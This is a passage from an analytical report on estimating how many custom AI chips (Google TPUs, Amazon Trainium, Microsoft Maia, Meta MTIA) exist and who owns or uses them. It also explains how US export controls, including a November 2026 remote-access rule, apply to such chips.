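Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle 90 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. Epoch AI says that most of its intervals for a chip in a given quarter have an upper end about twice the lower one. Some are wider, such as the interval for the old v4i in the last quarter of 2022, which runs from 12,600 to 31,200 chips, a factor of 2.5. The interval for Nvidia's A100 one quarter earlier is narrower, at 165,500 to 279,500 chips, a factor of 1.7.

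Intervals of this kind cover only the uncertainties that the modeller thought to include. Epoch AI now estimates the TPU stock at almost 4 million H100e. The January revision, made three weeks after the first release, was a larger percentage change than moving from that estimate to either end of its interval. Another revision to the assumed mix could therefore move the estimate outside the range.

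### The Trainium2 overestimate

Amazon's Trainium2 is the only custom chip whose owner has published a total that can be compared with an earlier estimate. Amazon reported 1.4 million chips a month after Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million.

Epoch AI had no purchase total to divide, so it began with the two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi. They belong to Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic. To get from those campuses to the whole fleet Epoch AI needed two more numbers:

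all Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

Epoch AI's current estimate puts about 714,000 chips at the Indiana campus and about 320,000 at the Mississippi campus at the end of 2025. It puts the two campuses' share of Anthropic's chips at 70 to 85 per cent, and Anthropic's share of the total at 60 to 90 per cent. Dividing the combined campus count by the midpoints of both ranges gives a total of 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom of the interval. The same campus counts give 2.5 million only if both shares are at their lowest values.

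The mistake was therefore probably in the scaling. If the campus counts are right, the two sites held about 74 per cent of all Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The estimate of 2.5 million implied that they held only 41 per cent and that nearly 1.5 million chips were elsewhere, about four times as many as Amazon's own total allows. Little evidence supported either share used in the scaling. One came from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the two campuses, was about 15 per cent of its capacity at the end of the year. The other was a guess. The campus counts are also uncertain, with a range of 500,000 to 1 million for Indiana alone, and may explain part of the error.

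Manufacturing estimates gave a better answer, though this was clear only in hindsight. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of just under 1.4 million for the two years. Nobody could have known in January that these were the sources to trust, because a year-old forecast is weak evidence and some other figures suggested a higher total. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Amazon had installed 1.3 million of its own AI chips of all types in 2024 alone.

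At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, the overestimate of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100e. That is less than 4 per cent of the world total, but more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China. The overestimate also distorts comparisons between companies. Adding 2.5 million Trainium2 chips to Amazon's estimated Nvidia holdings gives about 2.9 million H100e, slightly more than Microsoft's Nvidia holdings. With the corrected chip count, Amazon has about 2.1 million H100e.

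Amazon's one-sentence disclosure was far more precise than any earlier outside estimate, but it left some uncertainty. Epoch AI allows a margin of about 10 per cent because "landed" is ambiguous and because the total could be for the end of December or for the day of the announcement.

### Why the method works less well for Amazon

Google buys finished modules from one main supplier, which publishes a revenue figure in which TPUs are by far the largest item. Amazon does much of the design work itself and spreads the rest among several companies. If each Trainium2 chip costs $4,000, as SemiAnalysis estimates, 1.4 million of them cost Amazon about $5.6 billion. TSMC, the memory makers, Marvell and Alchip would each have received some of that money, but none reports a total for Trainium.

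Marvell's revenue is a poor substitute for Broadcom's as a basis for estimates. Marvell expects up to $11 billion from custom AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, but it has worked on both Microsoft's Maia and Amazon's Trainium, and an outsider would have to guess how much revenue comes from each. The resulting estimate would also cover only some of the Trainium chips, because Amazon's partner for Trainium3 is Alchip.

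Analysts can learn little about chip numbers from Amazon's own accounts. Amazon has the highest capital expenditure of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of that pays for warehouses and other retail buildings, according to Epoch AI's methodology on ownership. Amazon said its Trainium2 revenue grew by 150 per cent from the second quarter of 2025 to the third. However, that revenue came from renting chips to cloud customers, and analysts can't work out the number of chips from a growth rate without a starting amount.

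Estimates for Amazon's older and newer chips are even less certain than those for Trainium2. Figures from SemiAnalysis imply that Amazon received about 200,000 of its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while Omdia's imply roughly 1 million. This gap matters less because each of these chips has only about 30 per cent of a Trainium2's computing power, so even the higher figure adds just 200,000 H100e. The best public figure for Trainium3 is Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000 chips made in 2025, which Epoch AI found too uncertain to use.

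### What could break the TPU estimate

Google's supply chain is becoming more like Amazon's. Any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek, its second design partner, will be missing from Broadcom's revenue. If an analyst kept estimating Google's purchases from Broadcom's revenue alone, they would appear to flatten or fall when they had only shifted to MediaTek.

It is unclear from public reports which partner handles which chip. heise online tentatively assigned the 8i to MediaTek, but CRN reports that Broadcom is already shipping it. Price also complicates the estimates. A summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, weak evidence by itself, puts the cost of MediaTek's chip 20 to 30 per cent lower. At 25 per cent less, the same spending would buy a third more chips.

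Google could also bring the remaining design and purchasing work in-house and order wafers from TSMC directly. Analysts would then have no Broadcom revenue or margin to work from. At a 60 per cent margin, $12 billion of TPU sales represents only $4.8 billion of production cost, which would be spread across the accounts of TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers. Analysts already face roughly this problem with Trainium.

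Broadcom's customers have already changed enough to weaken the estimate. When Google provided about 90 per cent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, an error of a few percentage points in that share had little effect on the estimate. HSBC expected Google's share to fall to 78 per cent in 2026. Broadcom now has six custom-chip customers, and in its quarter from May to July it delivered large numbers of Ironwood chips to both Google and Anthropic (Toyo Keizai, *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*, 2026).

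Errors in these estimates have also grown with Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom expects about $58 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. If 70 per cent of that comes from custom accelerators, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU share of custom accelerator revenue would be $4.1 billion. At $12,000 per chip, that is about 340,000 Ironwoods, or nearly 800,000 H100e, slightly more than the Trainium2 overestimate. In 2025 the same ten-point error came to about 250,000 H100e.

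Finally, Broadcom could disclose less. Its managers voluntarily tell investors what share of its AI revenue comes from custom chips, and that share changes. Toyo Keizai puts it at 73 per cent for the May to July quarter. Without that disclosure, analysts would have to use an old figure. Applying 2025's 65 per cent to that quarter's $16.7 billion of AI revenue would miss $1.3 billion of custom chips, equivalent to more than 100,000 Ironwoods at the median price.

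Analysts have one way to rely less on Broadcom's revenue, a separate Epoch AI dataset that estimates how much of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity goes into Google's and Amazon's chips. Every accelerator needs these inputs, whoever designs or orders it. But the estimates end with 2025, and outsiders have to infer how suppliers divide their capacity among customers, as they do with Broadcom's revenue.

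### Totals, places and owners

Public tracking can establish the approximate total for a large family of chips. The error is probably within about 15 per cent for Nvidia, but an estimate for TPUs could be off by a third without anyone outside the companies noticing immediately. That is accurate enough to say that Google has several million H100e of its own chips, but not to detect 50,000 undeclared ones, which would fall within the margin of error.

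Estimates can omit smaller chip families entirely. In its first estimates of who owned AI chips, made in 2024, Epoch AI left out Amazon's, Microsoft's and Meta's designs because it knew of no public evidence that the companies were using them on a large scale. It now believes that Amazon alone received between 200,000 and 1 million of its older chips that year. Epoch AI thinks that the families it still omits make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, partly because it would expect to have heard more about a chip company as large as AMD. That argument is reasonable for companies that sell chips, which need customers to know about them, but weaker for Microsoft and Meta, which can install their own chips without advertising them. Ten per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be as much as 2 million H100e.

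Revenue figures don't show where chips are installed. Broadcom's $20 billion would be the same whether every TPU were in Iowa or half were in Singapore. Customs data can show which country chips went to. Epoch AI used import records to estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. To identify the specific building, analysts need other evidence, such as the satellite images used for the Rainier estimate.

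The total number of Nvidia chips is comparatively well known, but their owners are harder to identify than those of custom chips. Nvidia's chips go to many customers, often through server makers. Its regulatory filings give the revenue from its largest direct customers without naming them, and some of those customers may only resell the chips. Epoch AI therefore relies on estimates by Bloomberg and Omdia of what each hyperscaler buys. For TPUs, the total is harder to estimate, but until 2026 ownership was clear because Google was the only buyer. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, and it plans to revisit this as Broadcom sells TPUs to others. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest customer for custom chips in 2027, so from then on even an exact count of TPUs would not show how many belong to Google.

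## Own use, rental and sale: when a custom chip changes hands

In 2026 Google began delivering TPUs to other companies' data centres and supplying them through partners. A TPU may now belong to one company, be housed in a second company's data centre and run a third company's models. The information available to outsiders depends on which of four arrangements gives the user access to the chip.

### Four arrangements and the records they leave

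In own use, a hyperscaler runs its own work on its own chips, as Meta does with the MTIA. No outside customer pays for the chip, but own use still involves a sale, such as Broadcom's sale of a TPU to Google. Google records that purchase as capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lasting assets. According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's parent company spent $35.7 billion in the quarter, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure, and about 60 per cent of the infrastructure money went on servers. That server spending, roughly $20 billion, includes both TPUs and Nvidia chips and is not broken down between them.

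A customer who rents pays for computing capacity on chips that stay in the hyperscaler's building and on its books. The rental is recorded in a cloud contract and as cloud revenue, and neither record has to include the number of chips. Epoch AI leaves rentals out of its ownership estimates, so its figure for China excludes American chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. US rules allowed such rentals in early 2026.

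A chip sold into a customer's data centre changes both owner and location. The accounting also changes, because Google lists TPUs intended for sale as inventory and books revenue when it delivers them. Google knows the customer's name and the delivery address but doesn't have to publish either.

In the remaining arrangement, Google supplies TPUs to a partner or joint venture, which offers them to its own customers. If the partner buys the chips and rents them out, Google can see the sale, but perhaps only the partner can see the rental contract. If Google controlled a joint venture, the sale might not appear in Google's published accounts, because accounting rules would treat the delivery as a transfer within the group.

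| Arrangement | Owner of the chip | Main financial record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | Hyperscaler | Supplier's revenue, hyperscaler's capital expenditure | Number of chips, site |
| Rental | Hyperscaler | Cloud revenue | Number of chips, often the user |
| Sale | Customer | Inventory, then sales revenue | Often the customer and the site |
| Partner or joint venture | Usually the partner | Sale to the partner, then the partner's rental revenue | The final user |

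### How Google became a seller

For most of the TPU's history, Google either used the chips itself or rented them out. On the April 2026 call its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google "will begin to deliver TPUs to a select group of customers" in their own data centres. He gave the example of trading firms, which run demanding AI workloads and wanted the chips on their own premises, and said some frontier laboratories had asked for the same. Selling chips also increases Google's volumes, which lowers its costs. Pichai named Thinking Machines Lab, Hudson River Trading and Boston Dynamics as TPU customers but did not say which of them, if any, would have chips delivered.

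The first deliveries came in the second quarter of 2026. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, announced them on the next earnings call but, according to Network World, did not name the customers or describe the commercial terms. By the third-quarter call, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, counted more than 100 "significant TPU customers", according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. These customers start on Google's cloud and may later want systems of their own. Google was also "broadening availability to other providers" through a partnership with the cloud company Oracle and an agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure provider backed by the investment firm Blackstone. Besides using TPUs itself, Google earns money from them in three ways, according to Kurian, as reported in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s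 TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*: cloud rental, direct sale (Anthropic is a customer), and sale through a joint venture with Blackstone.

A Reuters report of 1 December 2026 dates Google's direct TPU sales to 2025, while Alphabet says it first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres between April and June 2026. Both can be right if Reuters is counting from the first agreements. ITPro reports that Anthropic announced plans in October 2025 to add up to one million TPUs during 2026, and the $10 billion order that Broadcom disclosed in September 2025 probably came from Anthropic too. The delivery date is the right one for counting installed chips, because an analyst who used the agreement dates would add the chips to customers' totals at least half a year too early.

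The Anthropic orders also show how hard it is to tell a sale from a rental. ITPro describes the April 2026 agreement, for a further 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, as one to "use" TPU capacity, which could mean a purchase, a rental or a mixture. Anthropic's $21 billion of orders with Broadcom look more like purchases, as does Broadcom's delivery of Ironwood chips to both Anthropic and Google in mid-2026. Kurian, however, describes Anthropic as a direct buyer from Google. It is unclear from public accounts whether Broadcom and Google are describing separate batches of chips or two steps in supplying the same batch. Adding together the million chips, Broadcom's orders and Google's hardware contracts may therefore count some TPUs three times.

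### How many TPUs leave Google

Alphabet has given few figures for its TPU sales. Revenue was small in the second quarter, and Tunguz quotes Ashkenazi as saying that cloud growth "accelerated meaningfully even after excluding the impact of TPU system sales". In the third quarter, Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing hardware contracts to come in 2027, and warned in April that this revenue would vary from quarter to quarter with shipments.

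The contracts appear in Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed business not yet booked as revenue. The backlog was $462 billion at the end of March, when it first included TPU hardware. Alphabet (2026) put it at $514 billion on the second-quarter call. By the third quarter it was $561 billion, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a partly machine-made Chinese translation of the third-quarter call. In April Ashkenazi said that ordinary cloud contracts made up the majority of the backlog, so hardware accounted for less than half, or under $231 billion. That is a very loose upper limit, and it covers several years of deliveries. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that cloud agreements still made up most of the backlog a quarter later.

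Inventory is a better guide to upcoming deliveries. Alphabet's inventory quadrupled to $10 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, and Kurian said on the next call that all the TPU inventory was matched to signed contracts, according to NetEase (网易). An outsider needs a price to estimate how many chips this represents, and only forecasts are available. In August, Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported. The bank expected revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt, with a gross margin of 30 per cent. At that margin, a gigawatt would cost Google about $18 billion to supply. If the whole $7.5 billion increase in inventory consisted of TPU systems, Google was holding about 0.4 gigawatts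 of them, somewhat more than the bank expected it to deliver by the end of the year. Some of the inventory was probably unassembled parts, so the true figure may be lower.

Since Anthropic's million TPUs correspond to just over a gigawatt, the same forecast implies a price of at least $26,000 per chip. Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood module, and the difference presumably covers the rest of the system and Google's margin. Dividing Google's TPU revenue by the $12,000 module cost would therefore give more than twice the true number of chips.

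Network World reported after the second quarter that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs, either for its own work or to rent out. Pichai said on that quarter's investor call that the first priority was to allocate what Google needs "to compete at the frontier".

The third-quarter accounts give a rough upper limit on Google's TPU sales. Google Cloud's revenue rose by $5.9 billion in three months, from $24.8 billion to $30.7 billion. If TPU sales had supplied the whole increase, they would have amounted to about 0.23 gigawatts at Morgan Stanley's price, or fewer than 230,000 chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the same quarter, so Google sold at most about three in ten of them. The share was probably far lower, since Kurian said that cloud growth was "very, very strong" without TPU sales. This estimate excludes any TPUs that Broadcom sold to Anthropic outside Google's accounts.

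Most TPUs stay with Google in 2026, but that could change by 2027. If each gigawatt still holds almost a million chips, 3.2 gigawatts is about 3 million TPUs, close to a year's output at Broadcom's rate in the third quarter of 2026. At Ironwood's performance, they would provide about 7 million H100e, nearly twice the computing power of all the TPUs in existence at the end of 2025. Google would then keep most of its new chips only if production roughly doubled. That is possible, because the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

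### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

There is much less evidence on the other three hyperscalers. ServerNews reports that Kurian told a Goldman Sachs conference that Google's TPU sales were twice those of the nearest rival hyperscaler. It also reports that unnamed analysts place Amazon ahead of Microsoft in selling AI chips to outside customers. Taken literally, both statements imply that at least one other hyperscaler sells its chips.

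Neither statement is precise enough to show that a Trainium or a Maia has changed owners. Kurian counts cloud rental among the ways Google makes money from TPUs, so his comparison may include rented chips. Amazon's Trainium2 revenue in 2025 came from cloud rental, and OpenAI's use of Maia could look like outside business even though Microsoft keeps the chips. ServerNews reports only that Meta is deploying the MTIA. On this evidence, Google is the only one of the four with confirmed deliveries to customers' own sites, and Amazon is the most likely to follow or to have already done so on a small scale.

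### Who counts as the owner

Epoch AI credits each custom chip to the hyperscaler that designed it. This rule worked while the same company designed, bought and operated the chip, but it can fail in several ways when those roles are split between companies.

Anthropic can use TPUs without buying them or renting them from Google. Investors can set up a financing vehicle, a company that exists to hold an asset and borrow against it, which buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's payments service the debt. The vehicle has legal title, its lenders can seize the chips if the payments stop, and Anthropic decides what runs on them. Epoch AI's rule for 2025 would assign these TPUs to Google, which neither owns nor uses them. A survey of AI laboratories' purchases would miss them, because Anthropic did not buy them. A survey that added the vehicle's assets to Anthropic's announced capacity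 would count them twice.

Epoch AI faced a milder version of this problem with Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis that xAI and outside investors jointly own. It credits the whole site to xAI "for simplicity". That is sensible for tracking which laboratory can train a large model, but it would be wrong for a regulator who needs to know whose permission is required to move or sell the chips.

A rent guarantee from Google makes it harder to tell who owns the chips in a data centre. Suppose a data-centre company owns a building, a smaller cloud company leases it and fills it with TPUs, and Google promises to pay the landlord if the tenant can't. The promise shows that Google has an interest in the site, but the TPUs could belong to Google, the tenant or a lender. A list of Google's own data centres would omit them. A list of large sites compiled from satellite images might attribute them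 to the landlord or the tenant, while a chip estimate based on Broadcom's revenue attributed them to Google, and anyone who combined the two would count them twice. If the tenant failed and Google took over the lease, Google might also end up running the TPUs, with no shipment or chip sale to record the change of control.

Amazon clearly owns its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, but Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic uses 60 to 90 per cent of them, or 840,000 to 1.26 million. Only the top of that range would justify saying that one laboratory uses almost all of them. A count by owner assigns every chip to Amazon, although Anthropic's share would amount to 560,000 to 840,000 H100e. Adding the chips Amazon owns to those Anthropic uses would count 1.4 million chips as 2.2 to 2.7 million. Owners and users therefore have to be listed in separate columns, and a rule aimed at companies that train large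 models needs the column for users.

Google planned to use more third-party computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 网易. If any of that capacity ran on TPUs that Google had sold, Google would be using chips that it had designed but that someone else now owned.

The errors multiply when the arrangements form a chain. For example, Broadcom might sell 100,000 Ironwoods to Google, which sells them in finished systems to a partner such as Crux AI, which rents them to a laboratory. The same chips would then appear in four public or potentially public records: Broadcom's revenue (about $1.2 billion at the prices above), Google's revenue (about $2.6 billion), the partner's assets, and the laboratory's announcement of the capacity.

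A careless total would include all four, but an analyst could also make the opposite mistake by subtracting the outside sales from Google's holdings without an entry for the partner. Epoch AI's "Other" category, for chips it cannot assign to a named owner, would keep the sold chips in the world total. It would not help with Oracle, which Epoch AI tracks by name but through its purchases from Nvidia. Any TPUs Oracle bought would be missing from Oracle's figure until someone added them separately.

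### What a sale makes visible

Analysts can track TPUs through Google's outside sales as well as its payments to Broadcom. Google now also has a reason to discuss its chips publicly, since it needs customers, and its inventory and backlog give some indication of deliveries months in advance. If Google began reporting TPU revenue every quarter, as Nvidia does for its computing products, outsiders could estimate the number sold in much the same way.

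The sold chips would then be roughly as visible as Nvidia's, with a fair estimate of the total but a poor one of who has them. If a buyer rents out its TPUs, even Google may not know who uses them. Sales have therefore made it harder to track who holds and who uses TPUs than when Google kept them all. Not every sale creates a government record, either. When an American trading firm takes delivery in the United States, the chip crosses no border between Google and the customer, so there is no export for US authorities to license.

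The TPUs that Google keeps are no easier to count than before, and neither are the chips of the other three companies. Subtracting the TPUs sold from the TPUs made could give a count that is far off, because production is only estimated. If the estimate of 800,000 TPUs from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 is off by a third, the error is about 270,000 chips, more than Google can have sold from its own stock in that quarter. Sales therefore bring a growing minority of TPUs into commercial records, but most remain outside them for now.

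## What US export controls cover, and what sets them off

US export controls cover custom accelerators on the same terms as Nvidia's chips, and they can apply to a chip that nobody has sold. They take effect when hardware leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes its user or use abroad. Shipping a chip straight from a Taiwanese factory to an American data centre does not trigger them, so a hyperscaler can install hundreds of thousands of its own chips this way without an export licence or report.

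The premise that oversight records a chip "when someone sells it or exports it" therefore combines two questions, whether the controls cover custom chips and whether anything happens to trigger those controls. Custom chips escape the controls because nothing triggers them.

### A performance test without brand names

BIS runs its controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sort goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Both depend on numerical limits that date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Neither lists brands or exempts chips that a company designs for itself.

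The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the rate is measured in trillions of steps per second. Chip makers count each step as two operations in their advertised rates, so in practice TPP is the advertised rate times the bit length. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which matches the figure in the National Law Review (2026). If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result, excluding rates that depend on skipping zeros.

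An earlier version of the rule, from October 2022, applied only to chips with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, whose links it had slowed down. The 2023 version dropped the link test and added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is measured in square millimetres and covers logic dies made with three-dimensional transistors, which all the chips discussed here use. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small chips, each just under the TPP limit.

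| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The next table applies these limits to the H100 and one chip from each hyperscaler, using the makers' published specifications. It includes Ironwood rather than an eighth-generation TPU because Ironwood is the newest TPU in general service. The MTIA is the version Meta introduced in 2024. A dash means the maker's main specifications don't give the die area.

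| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 36,912 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 10,672 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Over 5,000 | Over 40,000 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Meta MTIA (2024) | 354 | 2,832 | 421 | 6.7 | 3A090.a |

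The missing die areas don't affect the classification, because a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a whatever its size. Trainium2's TPP comes from its 16-bit rate (667 × 16), which gives a slightly higher figure than its 8-bit rate.

Only the MTIA falls under 3A090.a because of its performance density. Its TPP is well below 4,800, but its small die makes its density high enough to qualify. If the die were 14 per cent larger, the chip would fall under 3A090.b, which BIS controls less strictly. Meta's first MTIA, from 2023, had a TPP of only about 820 and falls outside both categories, so these controls don't cover any that remain in Meta's fleet, even on paper.

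A chip with a TPP under 4,800 is exempt from the category if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Meta's MTIA does not qualify for this exemption because Meta designed it for data centres, even though it does not market the chip to anyone.

A chip made in Taiwan can still fall under the EAR, because the foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips if US technology or equipment played a specified part in producing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it revised its chip controls in November 2026. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) adds that the chip remains under the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

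### Exports without a sale

The EAR define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. None of these requires a sale or a change of ownership. If Google sends a TPU to its own building abroad, it has exported the chip, even though the corporate group still owns it.

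Many exports need no licence. The exporter has to check the destination, where the recipient and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, and what the recipient will do with the chip. BIS receives a licence application only if one of these triggers a licence requirement.

The US government gets some information even about exports that need no licence. For most shipments from the United States worth more than $2,500, the exporter files an electronic declaration listing the consignee, value, quantity and, for controlled goods, the export-control category. A single Ironwood module, at $12,000, is well over that threshold. But no US export declaration is filed for a TPU shipped directly from Taiwan to Europe, because the shipment doesn't start in the United States, even though the EAR still cover the chip.

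### Five routes for a TPU

A TPU shipped from Taiwan to a Google data centre in Iowa meets the 3A090.a control thresholds as soon as it is finished, but its arrival in the United States is an import. The importer files a customs entry, and BIS requires no licence for the destination. The foundry has its own duties, which depend largely on who designed the chip. Once the TPU is in Iowa, Google can move it to Ohio, rent it out or sell it to another American company, and none of these is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

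Suppose that Google instead ships the chip from the United States to its data centre in Hamina, Finland. This is an export, but BIS does not require a licence to send the chip to Finland. It might have required one under its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule that extended licence requirements to the whole world, with exceptions for allies. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The shipment would therefore create a customs declaration but no licence file.

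Since November 2026 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. Google can equip a site in Singapore without one because its parent has its headquarters in the United States, but only if the exporter reports the shipment to BIS. This exclusion applies only to those five countries. BIS also requires licences for countries in its groups D:1 and D:4, listed for national-security and missile-technology reasons, and Google would generally need one to equip its own site there. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as a licence requirement with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

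If Google sells the TPU to a foreign cloud company, the buyer's nationality matters as well as its location. A sale to a French company for a site in France generally needs no licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a sale to a company with a Chinese parent needs one anywhere outside the United States. BIS normally refuses applications for these sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a narrow route to approval for China-bound chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. One condition is a TPP below 21,000, which Trainium2 meets and Ironwood does not.

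A sale can also set off the rules when the chip stays where it is. If Google sold a rack in Hamina to a Finnish cloud company that kept running it in the same room, the end user would change, making the sale an in-country transfer, though again it would usually need no licence. The sale would count because someone else had taken over the machine, so a change of legal owner that left Google in control would not necessarily count.

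Under BIS's older guidance, renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. A German company can still rent any number of TPUs in Finland without a licence. The rules changed for Chinese companies in November 2026, but only for chips outside the United States.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 15 November 2026. The rule became available for public inspection the next day and took effect on 19 November. Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, which is unusual for a BIS rule. According to the National Law Review, it closes three routes Chinese companies used to get advanced computing power without a licence: renting chips abroad, diverting them through third countries, and having their own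 designs made at foreign foundries.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rentals by controlling how foreign data centres use chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a chip is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Group D:5 contains the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

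The rule has no separate threshold for custom chips, so the limit translates into hardware as follows.

| Chip | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 758 |
| Google Ironwood | 326 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,125 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | About 300 |
| Meta MTIA (2024) | 4,238 |

These are small quantities. At Epoch AI's median price, 326 Ironwood modules cost Google about $3.9 million, and Broadcom ships that many TPUs in about an hour at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The withdrawn diffusion rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of those 326 modules.

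Chips from different makers also count towards the same total. An operator that rents a Chinese company 200 Ironwoods (7.4 million TPP) and 300 H100s (4.7 million) is over the limit, although neither group would exceed it alone. An operator that tracked only its Nvidia chips would miss this.

Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the rule if the sites are "linked", meaning they share work and resources as a single system. The connection can be purely digital. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a supplier may need a licence if the data centre serves, say, a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one.

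The threshold is only useful if someone knows who the customers are, and BIS places much of the burden of finding out on the supplier. It expects the supplier to obtain evidence that the foreign data centre has checked its customers, including who owns or controls them, and to produce that evidence for BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that where no licence is needed, the supplier must also warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

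A hyperscaler that equips its own foreign site is both the supplier and the data centre operator, so it has to examine its own customer checks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule has no exception for data centres run by US companies. If Google's site in Finland began renting 400 Ironwoods to a Chinese company, Google would need a licence even if the chips had been there for years, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.

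This extends oversight to custom chips. An event in a hyperscaler's own building, involving hardware it has never sold, can now require an application to the US government. The government would learn something from the application about the rented chips and their user, but nothing about the rest of the site.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule excludes systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online retailers. This exclusion depends on how the customer uses the computing power, so Meta's MTIA chips do not qualify automatically, even though Meta built many of them for that kind of work. To rely on the exclusion, a supplier must give BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and a description of its checks, according to Katten's *Commerce Department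 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten also points out that the rule's preamble contradicts the exclusion by suggesting that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days anyway.

Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says that this phrase always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the data centre's computing power. On that reading, a data centre well below 12 million TPP could be in breach. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves.

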